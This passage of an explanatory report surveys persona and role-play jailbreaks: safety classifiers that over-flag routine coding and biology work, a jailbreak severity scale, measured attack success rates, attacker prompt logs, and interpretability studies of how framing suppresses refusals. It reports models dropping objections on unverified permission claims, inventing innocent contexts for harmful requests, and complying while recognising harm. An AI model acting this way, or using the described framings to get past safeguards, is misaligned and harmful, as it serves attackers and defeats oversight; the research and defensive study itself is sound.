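Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. As with a rule that flags personas, even a small increase could affect many more ordinary users than attackers.

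Moussouris had predicted this in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that attackers can use other models. She also expected that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, so they would have to put up with the interruptions.

A false positive does less harm if the request falls back to Opus 4.8 than if it is refused, because the programmer still gets an answer. But Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so falling back to it does little to stop an attacker seeking those vulnerabilities, unless that model declines to help. The new block is more useful if the same technique could also have revealed complex vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 can find.

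It is hard to tell from public figures how often harmless requests trigger a fallback. Anthropic reported early on that fewer than 5% of sessions involved one, but that figure combines correct flags with mistakes and does not separate programmers or biologists from other users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* observed at launch that examples of the filters at work were spreading online and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. Such examples show that mistakes happen but not how often, because people are more likely to post a ridiculous mistake than an ordinary conversation.

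### Redrawing the line in biology

Biology provides better evidence about false positives. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries because it believed the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. It expected this to send many harmless requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

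Harmful and beneficial biology can be hard to tell apart. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that reacted to any mention of toxins would block such research. People with bad intentions can also describe dangerous work as ordinary research.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for which content to block and which to allow, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then used the revised rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Finally, it checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful material and research that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes.

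In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches what it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. Anthropic gives no corresponding figure for harmful requests that the new version misses, so these results don't show whether the update made the system less safe.

Better rules and training examples can lower the scores of harmless requests while keeping those of harmful ones high, which a higher threshold cannot do. The new cybersecurity classifier blocks Amazon's technique, but it does so partly by flagging more ordinary work.

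Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. The pupil's paracetamol question is presumably one of these. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5 after the update, so it remained unsuitable for much professional research.

### A scale for severity

During the June dispute, companies and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Anthropic published an early version for cybersecurity after Fable 5's return. It rates a jailbreak from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes:

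| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
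| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker needs once they know the technique | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software or if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they cannot lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

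Capability gain depends on when a jailbreak is assessed. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak, with essentially the same output, would get CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

On this scale, the Amazon technique would score high for discoverability, since newspapers printed the three words. But if Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models are right, the technique added little or no capability and would rate at or near the bottom. If Sacks was right that it opened the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, it would rate near the top. The rating depends on whether the technique can also get results from Fable 5 that other models can't produce, and testing that would settle the dispute.

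Many persona prompts would also score high for discoverability, because people share them openly, and some need little skill to use. Their severity would depend mainly on what they get the model to reveal. A prompt that got the model to state the maximum dose of paracetamol, which is public information, would have a capability gain of zero.

### Fable 5.2 and the November pause

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded.

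Verifying users' identities addresses part of the problem that the Amazon case exposed. If an attacker and a defender send the same request to fix some code, a classifier whose only input is the request will give both the same result. An identity check can distinguish them, and rewording the request doesn't change the outcome of that check. Verification helps less for a small company or a volunteer programmer who never applies for it.

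On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep pace with development. Anthropic also delayed training its next model, but mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. As Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the current models remain available, so Fable 5.2 continues to run behind its existing classifiers.

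## How often persona framing works on current models

In May 2026, Cisco published attack success rates for 15 proprietary models. Role-play succeeded in about 30% of attempts, the highest rate among five approaches that used several messages. But success rates varied far more between models than between approaches. In a later test, fixed prompts, including a role-play prompt, almost never worked on two newer Claude models.

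### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report two kinds of test. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 prompts and answered each one once. In the multi-turn test, an attacker could change approach after each reply, and the 15 models faced 6,986 such attacks in total. These are the success rates for eight of the 15 configurations:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
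|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but was more than twice as vulnerable in longer exchanges. Amazon's models did better in the longer exchanges. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the differences between their results don't measure only the effect of extra messages.

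Across all the models, multi-turn attacks using role-play succeeded 29.89% of the time, compared with 20.04% for gradual escalation, the least effective approach. For each approach, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. The choice of model therefore affected success much more than the use of role-play did.

The "Imposter AI" procedure had the highest success rate among the single-turn prompts, at 37.50%. Conley and Chang explain it only as impersonation, which could mean that the prompt gave the model a persona or that the prompt was written as if it came from another AI system. The figure therefore may not be a success rate for personas.

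The two Grok rows are the same model with reasoning on and off. The multi-turn rate was about half as high with reasoning on. One model isn't enough evidence that reasoning helps in general, but GPT-5's reasoning model was also safer than its fast one in OpenAI's tests.

Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's test records without judging the answers again. Cisco's researchers had chosen many of the prompts because they were difficult to resist, and they tested the models without the instructions and filters that a finished product would add. The rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often a jailbreak would succeed against a service like the homework company's.

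### Fixed roles and tailored prompts

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three later models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. One set of attacks put each request into six fixed templates, including a DAN-style role, encoded text and a Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia template is the closest of these to a search-engine role, since both present the answer as reference material.

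In a second attack, another language model rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, for example by appealing to authority or using role-play. In a third, the attacking model kept revising its prompts in response to the target's answers. Five models from different companies classified the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four labeled harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
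|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Franco pooled the results for the six templates, but the totals still give an upper limit on the success rate of the DAN-style role-play template. Each template was used in 7,826 attempts per model. Even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from the role-play template, its success rate would be only 1.0%. For Fable 5, with 17 successes, the limit is 0.2%. The same limits apply to the Wikipedia template.

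A role may still help when an attacker fits it to a particular request, and the persuasive rewrites could include such roles. Fable 5.1 was much more vulnerable to those rewrites than Fable 5, but Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could explain part of the difference.

Much of Fable 5's lower success rate under repeated revision came from prompts that got no reply. Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got a reply, the two models' success rates were almost the same, at about 10%. A classifier may have stopped the requests that Fable 5 didn't answer.

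According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, the firm Neo Research found that the very old "Do Anything Now" persona still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while two other Chinese models, Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6, resisted it. Older small models were especially vulnerable. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues used role-play to get dangerous information from both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-1.5-flash on all 40 of their test questions.

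For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, a US government centre within NIST, sent several models 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, refused most of the requests in both cases. The assessment does not report results for role-play separately.

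Yet GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that asked for working exploits in wording that wasn't openly malicious. As with the request to fix code in the Fable 5 case, an ordinary description of the task succeeded where a harmful-sounding one would probably have been refused.

### What real attackers wrote

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analyses prompt logs that attackers left behind while using AI tools. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, also found legitimate security researchers in the logs and could not always tell the two apart. It describes in words how common each approach was:

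| Approach | What Talos observed |
|---|---|
| Claiming to own the equipment or have permission | One of the most common approaches, and often enough by itself |
| Calling the work a security competition or a paid search for bugs | Many successful cases |
| Dividing a task into less suspicious parts | Effective, with no indication of how common |
| Saving a general permission or a persona for later use | Some successful cases |
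| Sophisticated encoding or other technical tricks | None |

Many of the roles in the logs described the user, not the model. In a note saved to the model's memory, one fraudster claimed to be a professional security tester whose targets were all approved in advance. The model then read this claim at the start of every session.

One attacker gave a model the persona of a criminal hacker called Alex. The model still refused to look for weaknesses in an app, so the attacker had to switch to a model without safeguards. The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus gave more than a dozen AI agents narrow jobs, such as scout, which were closer to functional personas. Talos found hardly any refusals from these agents, but attributes this to the small size of each task and the neutral wording of the instructions.

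Plain claims could be very effective. When a man wanted to send bulk email to old address lists, the model first objected, calling the plan "phishing-adjacent". He then said that the recipients had been members of his website. The model accepted this without evidence, dropped its objection and made up an explanation for why the lists carried other companies' names.

In other cases, models asked for proof of permission before they would test a company's systems. Repeating that the work was part of a bug-finding programme was sometimes enough to change their answer.

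The logs don't provide a success rate. They come from people who carelessly left their files exposed, and anyone who gave up after one refusal would have left few records. Most of the users were also writing software or testing security, and the same task in those fields can be legal or criminal depending on who owns the system.

That may be why simple claims worked in the logs while Franco's fixed templates failed. If someone asks for help testing a network, having permission would make the request acceptable. Telling the model to act as a search engine adds no fact that would do so, and an openly harmful request is still harmful whichever role the model plays.

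### When an answer counts as a success

Some studies measure refusals, which are easy to detect, and others measure harmful answers. The two measures can give very different results. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported that persona prompts cut refusals by 50% to 70% across several models. In one test, GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, but its harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. A model can stop refusing and still avoid the question, for example by changing the subject. An answer can also begin with a refusal and then supply the information, in which case it counts as both a refusal and a harmful answer.

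Judging models also disagree about which answers are harmful. Franco's five judges assessed the same 6,840 answers, and GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0%. In one series of attacks on Opus 4.8, the full panel confirmed 15.5% of the successes that a single scoring model had reported. A study that relied on one judge could therefore have published a success rate several times as high as the panel's from the same answers.

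A harder problem is that an answer may look harmful but be wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 deliberately misleading answers that models gave instead of refusing. The answers were supposed to look dangerous but contain errors. Five other judging methods each counted between 57.1% and 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks.

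Wu and colleagues propose a stricter procedure. A model splits an answer into steps, searches the web to check whether each one is correct and relevant, and works out which steps depend on earlier ones. It then scores the answer from 0 to 1 for how well someone could use it. A score above 0.25 counts as a success.

Another test checked whether judges notice when steps are in the wrong order. It used 137 everyday how-to guides, each with a version in which at least one step came before something it depended on, like running a program before installing it. Three of the five older methods changed their verdict on at most 17% of the guides they had originally counted as successes, while the new procedure changed its verdict on 61%.

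Wu and colleagues applied the procedure to answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers, so many published success rates may overstate how often jailbreaks produce usable help. But the procedure also accepted 42.2% of the deliberately misleading answers, though nobody had checked that each of those answers contained an error.

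Whether a wrong answer should count as a successful jailbreak depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants its model to refuse will regard any attempt to answer as a failure, but someone estimating the danger needs to know whether the answer would work. This matters for simulated search results, which can look convincing and still be wrong.

### Whether a jailbreak makes answers worse

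A jailbreak could also make answers less useful by distracting the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measured this by comparing Claude models' scores on five multiple-choice tests, mainly on biology, with and without 28 jailbreaks.

Under the jailbreaks, the small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which the model had to decode before answering the question. Those based on role-play or prompt injection typically lowered the scores of Sonnet 4 and the more capable models by less than 10%. A strong model that adopts an assigned role will therefore probably answer about as well as it normally does.

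The best jailbreak in CAISI's tests tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which seems to conflict with the results from Zhu and colleagues. But GLM-5.2 may have left out details because it was still partly refusing CAISI's malicious requests. Zhu and colleagues used exam questions that the models would normally answer, so a lower score reflected lost ability.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's safety classifiers, using 25 harmful biology requests, and most almost never got past them. The exceptions they discuss are an automated attack, a prompt injection and some complex ciphers. Role-play left the stronger models' abilities largely intact, but apparently did little to hide a harmful request from a separate classifier.

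### Retries and updates

Attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Franco's persuasive rewrites succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 3% of cases, with one attempt per request. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts would raise the chance of success to about 46%, but attempts on the same request are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, 3% of requests would succeed every time and the rest never would, so retrying wouldn't help the attacker. The true chance after 20 attempts is presumably between 3% and 46%, but one attempt per request isn't enough to estimate it.

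Studies also define an attempt differently. Conley and Chang counted individual attacks, with almost five in an average conversation, while CAISI reported only the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model. Choices like these may explain why two tests of GPT-5.2 produced such different multi-turn success rates. VentureBeat reported that Promptfoo, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, measured a 4.3% success rate at the start and 78.5% over several turns. Cisco measured 4.74% in a single turn and 23.50% over multiple turns. OpenAI's system card for the model had no equivalent measurement, according to VentureBeat.

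Published rates also go out of date as developers replace their models, and the newest models in Cisco's comparison are already several releases old. Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on V4-Pro. In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three Claude models and the easiest to jailbreak.

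## What role-play changes inside the model

Success rates show how often a frame works, but not why. Researchers first looked for the reason in how developers train models, and later in the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. The later work needs access to those numbers, so the studies described here use open models, which anyone can download.

### Competing goals

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) explains that jailbreaks can work because following instructions competes with refusing harm. This applies to roles as well as output formats, because a refusal would also break an instruction to stay in a role. The paper also describes mismatched generalisation, in which a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training didn't prepare it for. It uses both ideas to design jailbreaks and tests them on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

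It is unclear whether a model that answers a harmful request inside a role fails to detect the harm, or detects it and answers anyway. In the first case, developers need to train the model to recognise harmful requests in more settings. In the second, they need to make sure that detecting harm affects the answer.

### Harmfulness and refusal as directions

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which each layer updates. Researchers can average the hidden states for many questions about medicines, then subtract the average for many questions about cookery. They call the result a direction, because adding it to a hidden state moves that state away from the cookery questions and towards the medicine ones. Adding a direction in this way is called steering. If steering a question about soup makes the model write about tablets, the direction influences the answer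 and isn't just a by-product of the topic.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Earlier work had found a direction that controls refusal, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They then recorded hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt. Between these two positions are a few chat template tokens, fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

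At the end of the request, the model's hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. A harmful request that the model went on to answer was still closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, after the template tokens, the states grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, so the same request was now closer to the ones it answered. Removing the template tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that a refusal sometimes forms only in those last few tokens.

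To check that the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the added question, steering along either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request.

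In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one reader objected that "No" is an answer, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal in this test. The researchers replied that the direction may mostly encode the words a model has learned to use when refusing, rather than a deeper decision to decline. The objection is a good reason to be careful with the name "refusal direction", but it doesn't affect the finding that harmfulness has its own direction.

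Zhao and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was weak across jailbreak prompts, but that the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some kinds of jailbreak. In those cases the models seem to have represented the request as harmful and answered anyway. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to keep the harmfulness and refusal directions linked, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the answer begins. The results may differ because the studies used different attacks or measured at different tokens. The two studies don't settle what role-play does inside the model.

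### The safety-relay study

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested role-play directly in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They took 920 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a benign counterpart for each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They then put both versions into four "wrappers", each of which gave the model a professional role, a scene, and instructions for the answer.

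The four models were fairly small. The table shows the share of harmful requests each one refused. The framed figures are averages over the four frames.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, framed | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
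| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% to between 0% and 10.4%. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts also came with a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, while the framed prompts did not. But the missing message can't explain most of the drop. Gemma accepts no system messages, so its two sets of prompts differed only in the frame, and its refusals still fell steeply. In a later test that treated system messages the same way throughout, the average refusal rate for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 fell from 78.0% to 4.4%.

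Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how strongly each model distinguished harmful requests from benign ones. They computed a contrast by averaging the hidden states for the harmful requests and subtracting the average for their benign counterparts. Because the paired requests share a topic and a form, the contrast should mostly reflect the harmful goal. The researchers calculated it for the request's tokens and again for the template tokens just before the answer.

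To compare the contrast inside a frame with the contrast for plain requests, they used a projection score:

ρ = (δ · r) / |r|²

Here r is the plain contrast, δ is the contrast inside the frame, δ · r is their dot product, and |r|² is the squared length of r. The study adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A score near 1 means the contrast keeps about its full strength in its original direction inside the frame, and a score near 0 means it keeps almost none.

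Real contrasts have far more than two numbers, but two are enough to show how the score works. If the plain contrast is (2, 0), its squared length is 4. A framed contrast of (1.6, 0.3) gives a dot product of 1.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.2 and a score of 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. A framed contrast of (0.2, 0.5) gives a dot product of 0.4 and a score of 0.1. The 0.5 adds nothing because the plain contrast is zero in that dimension. A low score can therefore mean that the contrast has shrunk, turned in another direction, or both.

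The measured scores resemble these two cases. The table shows scores for the three models that still refused some framed requests, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Requests | Score at the request | Score where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, frame removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, frame removed the refusal | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
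| HarmBench, model still refused | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

At the request, most of the contrast survived the role-play frame, whether or not the model went on to refuse. By the start of the answer, little of it was left, and the least remained when the model no longer refused. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, where the relay is the proposed link between the contrast and the refusal. Even when a model still refused, well over half of the original contrast was gone by the start of the answer, so a refusal doesn't seem to need all of it.

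The contrast had both shrunk and turned, but the shrinking was more closely tied to lost refusals. The contrast was shorter relative to its plain length for lost refusals than for kept ones in all 20 comparisons, but it had turned further from its original direction in only 13.

Part of the gap between the high scores at the request and the later scores comes from how the models are built. They process text from left to right, so text after the request can't change the request's hidden states. In all four frames, the instructions for the answer came after the request, so they could affect only the later measurement. The contrast is also an average over many requests, so it doesn't show that a model had recognised the harm in any particular one.

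### How the role, the scene and the instructions combine

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each frame into a role, a scene, and output instructions that gave the task and the rules for the answer. They tested every combination on 457 pairs of requests. The table shows the results for the harmful requests, averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

| Added to the plain request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
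|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Role | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scene | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Output instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Role and scene | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Role and output instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scene and output instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The role had little effect by itself. Added separately, the three parts raised the share of harmful answers by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points, which sum to 21.6, but adding all three together raised it by about 66 points. With Qwen3 included in the average, adding the scene to the output instructions raised the share by 38.4 points, and adding the output instructions to the scene raised it by 53.7. Adding the role to both raised it by another 12.4.

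The scene and the output instructions accounted for most of the increase without any role. Comparing only plain requests with complete persona prompts might have made the persona seem responsible for all of it. But the role mattered much more in some combinations than in others. For example, it added 31.2 points when the scene was already there, although neither had much effect alone.

These figures depend on models that judged the answers, and nobody checked a representative sample by hand. The judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how the effects would change if all the uncertain or ambiguous labels were wrong in the least favourable way. The effect of adding the scene to the output instructions would shrink from 38.4 to 9.9 points, and the effect of adding the output instructions to the scene would shrink from 53.7 to 17.9. The role's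 effect could change from an increase of 12.4 points to a decrease of 26.5. Such one-sided errors are unlikely, but the evidence for the role's own effect is the weakest of the three.

### Restoring the refusal

A weaker contrast might accompany the loss of refusals without causing it. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and edited the hidden states just before the answer. They subtracted the framed contrast from the plain one and added the difference to the states of the framed harmful requests. In the two-number example, the difference is (2, 0) − (0.2, 0.5) = (1.8, −0.5), and adding it once restores the original contrast. They tried several strengths in each layer, including some greater than needed to restore the contrast.

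With the best settings, the edit made Llama refuse 100% of the harmful requests it had previously answered under each frame. Gemma refused between 92.3% and 100% of them on AdvBench, depending on the frame. Qwen3 was less consistent: the edit raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points under one frame and 0.2 under another. The opposite edit, which removed the contrast's direction from plain harmful requests, made Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 stop refusing most of them. In Qwen3 it lowered refusals by at most 6.4 points on AdvBench and 33.7 on HarmBench. The states just before the answer can therefore influence whether these models refuse, though not equally in all of them. But the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests and reported the strongest results, so the edit that restored refusals might work less well on new requests.

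A stricter test applied a related edit to requests that had not been used to build it. The edit moved the model's hidden states towards their average for prompts with no scene or role. Harmful answers fell by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, but refusals of the benign counterparts rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Because Gemma refused nearly everything after the edit, the method is useful for studying refusals but not as a safeguard.

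A narrower edit in Llama looked more selective. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. The researchers replaced the output of three heads in one layer with what those heads produce when the scene is missing. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points.

Even so, this doesn't show that the edit preserves helpful answers, because Llama gave few before the edit. Only 14.3% of its answers to the framed benign requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or off topic. The result also comes from one model and one frame. The researchers could not establish what the three heads do. They suspected that the heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it, but rewording an instruction without changing its purpose also changed the results.

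Further tests suggest that the pattern isn't limited to the main experiment. Qwen3 still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of the framed AdvBench requests with its reasoning turned on. Prompts inspired by GUARD, the automated method from Jin and colleagues, also produced a strong contrast at the request and a weak one where the answer begins. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, one frame raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. The same frame was less effective on this model than on the small Llama, which gave harmful answers to about 82% of requests in a separate test.

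### Distance from the default assistant

Researchers have also studied what happens to the model's usual character during role-play. A model can imitate many kinds of speaker, and its later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this character in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

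Researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions meant to bring out differences between the roles. They averaged the model's hidden states for each role, using only the answers in which it actually played that role, and did the same for answers it gave as its usual assistant self. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of all the fully played roles to the average for the usual assistant.

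The axis closely matches the main way the roles differ. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie near the assistant, while bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lie far away. Steering models away from the assistant made them more likely to take on a role completely. When asked to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and maker, but after steering it introduced itself as a software developer called Alex Carter with over ten years of experience.

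Lu and colleagues then tested persona jailbreaks from an earlier dataset, using 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona designed to be willing to answer it. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without a persona, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers. With steering, the models in most cases discussed the subject and gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

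In another test, the models first answered an innocuous question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. Models that were further from the assistant after the first answer tended to answer the second question harmfully more often, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Models close to the assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. Distance from the assistant isn't harmful in itself, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far away, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

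To hold a model near its default character, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h · v is the state's position along the axis, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, then h · v − τ is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 3, then h · v − τ is −2, which is smaller than 0, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. Capping therefore changes only states whose position is below τ, whereas ordinary steering pushes every state.

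The researchers set the minimum at about the assistant's typical position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, while scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. The researchers chose these settings for their good results on the same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. Even from the lowest starting rate, 65.3%, a 60% cut would leave more than a quarter of the answers harmful.

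In one of their conversations, the effect of a role faded over time. They told Qwen to play an information broker who helps people with insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, but requests for explanations and practical advice raised it again. By the end, Qwen was back in the assistant's normal range, and in half of the repeated runs it refused the next harmful question. With capping, Qwen still played the broker but suggested lawful alternatives or refused.

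### Recognising the risk and answering anyway

Models that write out their reasoning before answering provide another kind of evidence. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, tested models in role-play and found cases where the written reasoning described a request as risky but the model still complied. They compare this with moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse conduct they know is wrong. The most common excuse in the models' reasoning was that the action served a good purpose, and the second most common was disregard for its consequences.

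Here too, malicious personas made the models comply with more unsafe requests, while benign personas made them safer. This fits the difference between the angel and the demon, and Hu and colleagues' finding that the role of a safety monitor increased refusals.

A model can also invent an innocent context for a harmful request itself. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave open reasoning models 313 plainly harmful requests without any role or scene. Before further training on subjects such as maths and programming, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After it, they did so 60% to 95% of the time. In many of these cases, the reasoning included an innocent explanation that nobody had offered, such as that the user might be a security professional or a writer. Yet when asked to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

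Inside one of the models, the signal for harmfulness weakened as these excuses appeared in the reasoning, and strengthening the signal restored refusals. The excuses therefore seem to have changed the model's assessment of the request's harmfulness during reasoning. In the safety-relay study by Chowdhury and colleagues, however, most of the contrast remained at the request. The two descriptions could both be right, because that study stopped measuring before the model had written anything, while Yong and Bach followed the signal through the reasoning.

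Safety training still affects how models play a part. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how faithfully models portray characters ranging from virtuous to villainous, and found that the portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral. Models struggled most with deceit, manipulation and selfishness. This is compatible with the jailbreak results, because a model can play a villain unconvincingly and still include dangerous information.

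### Functional personas and closed models

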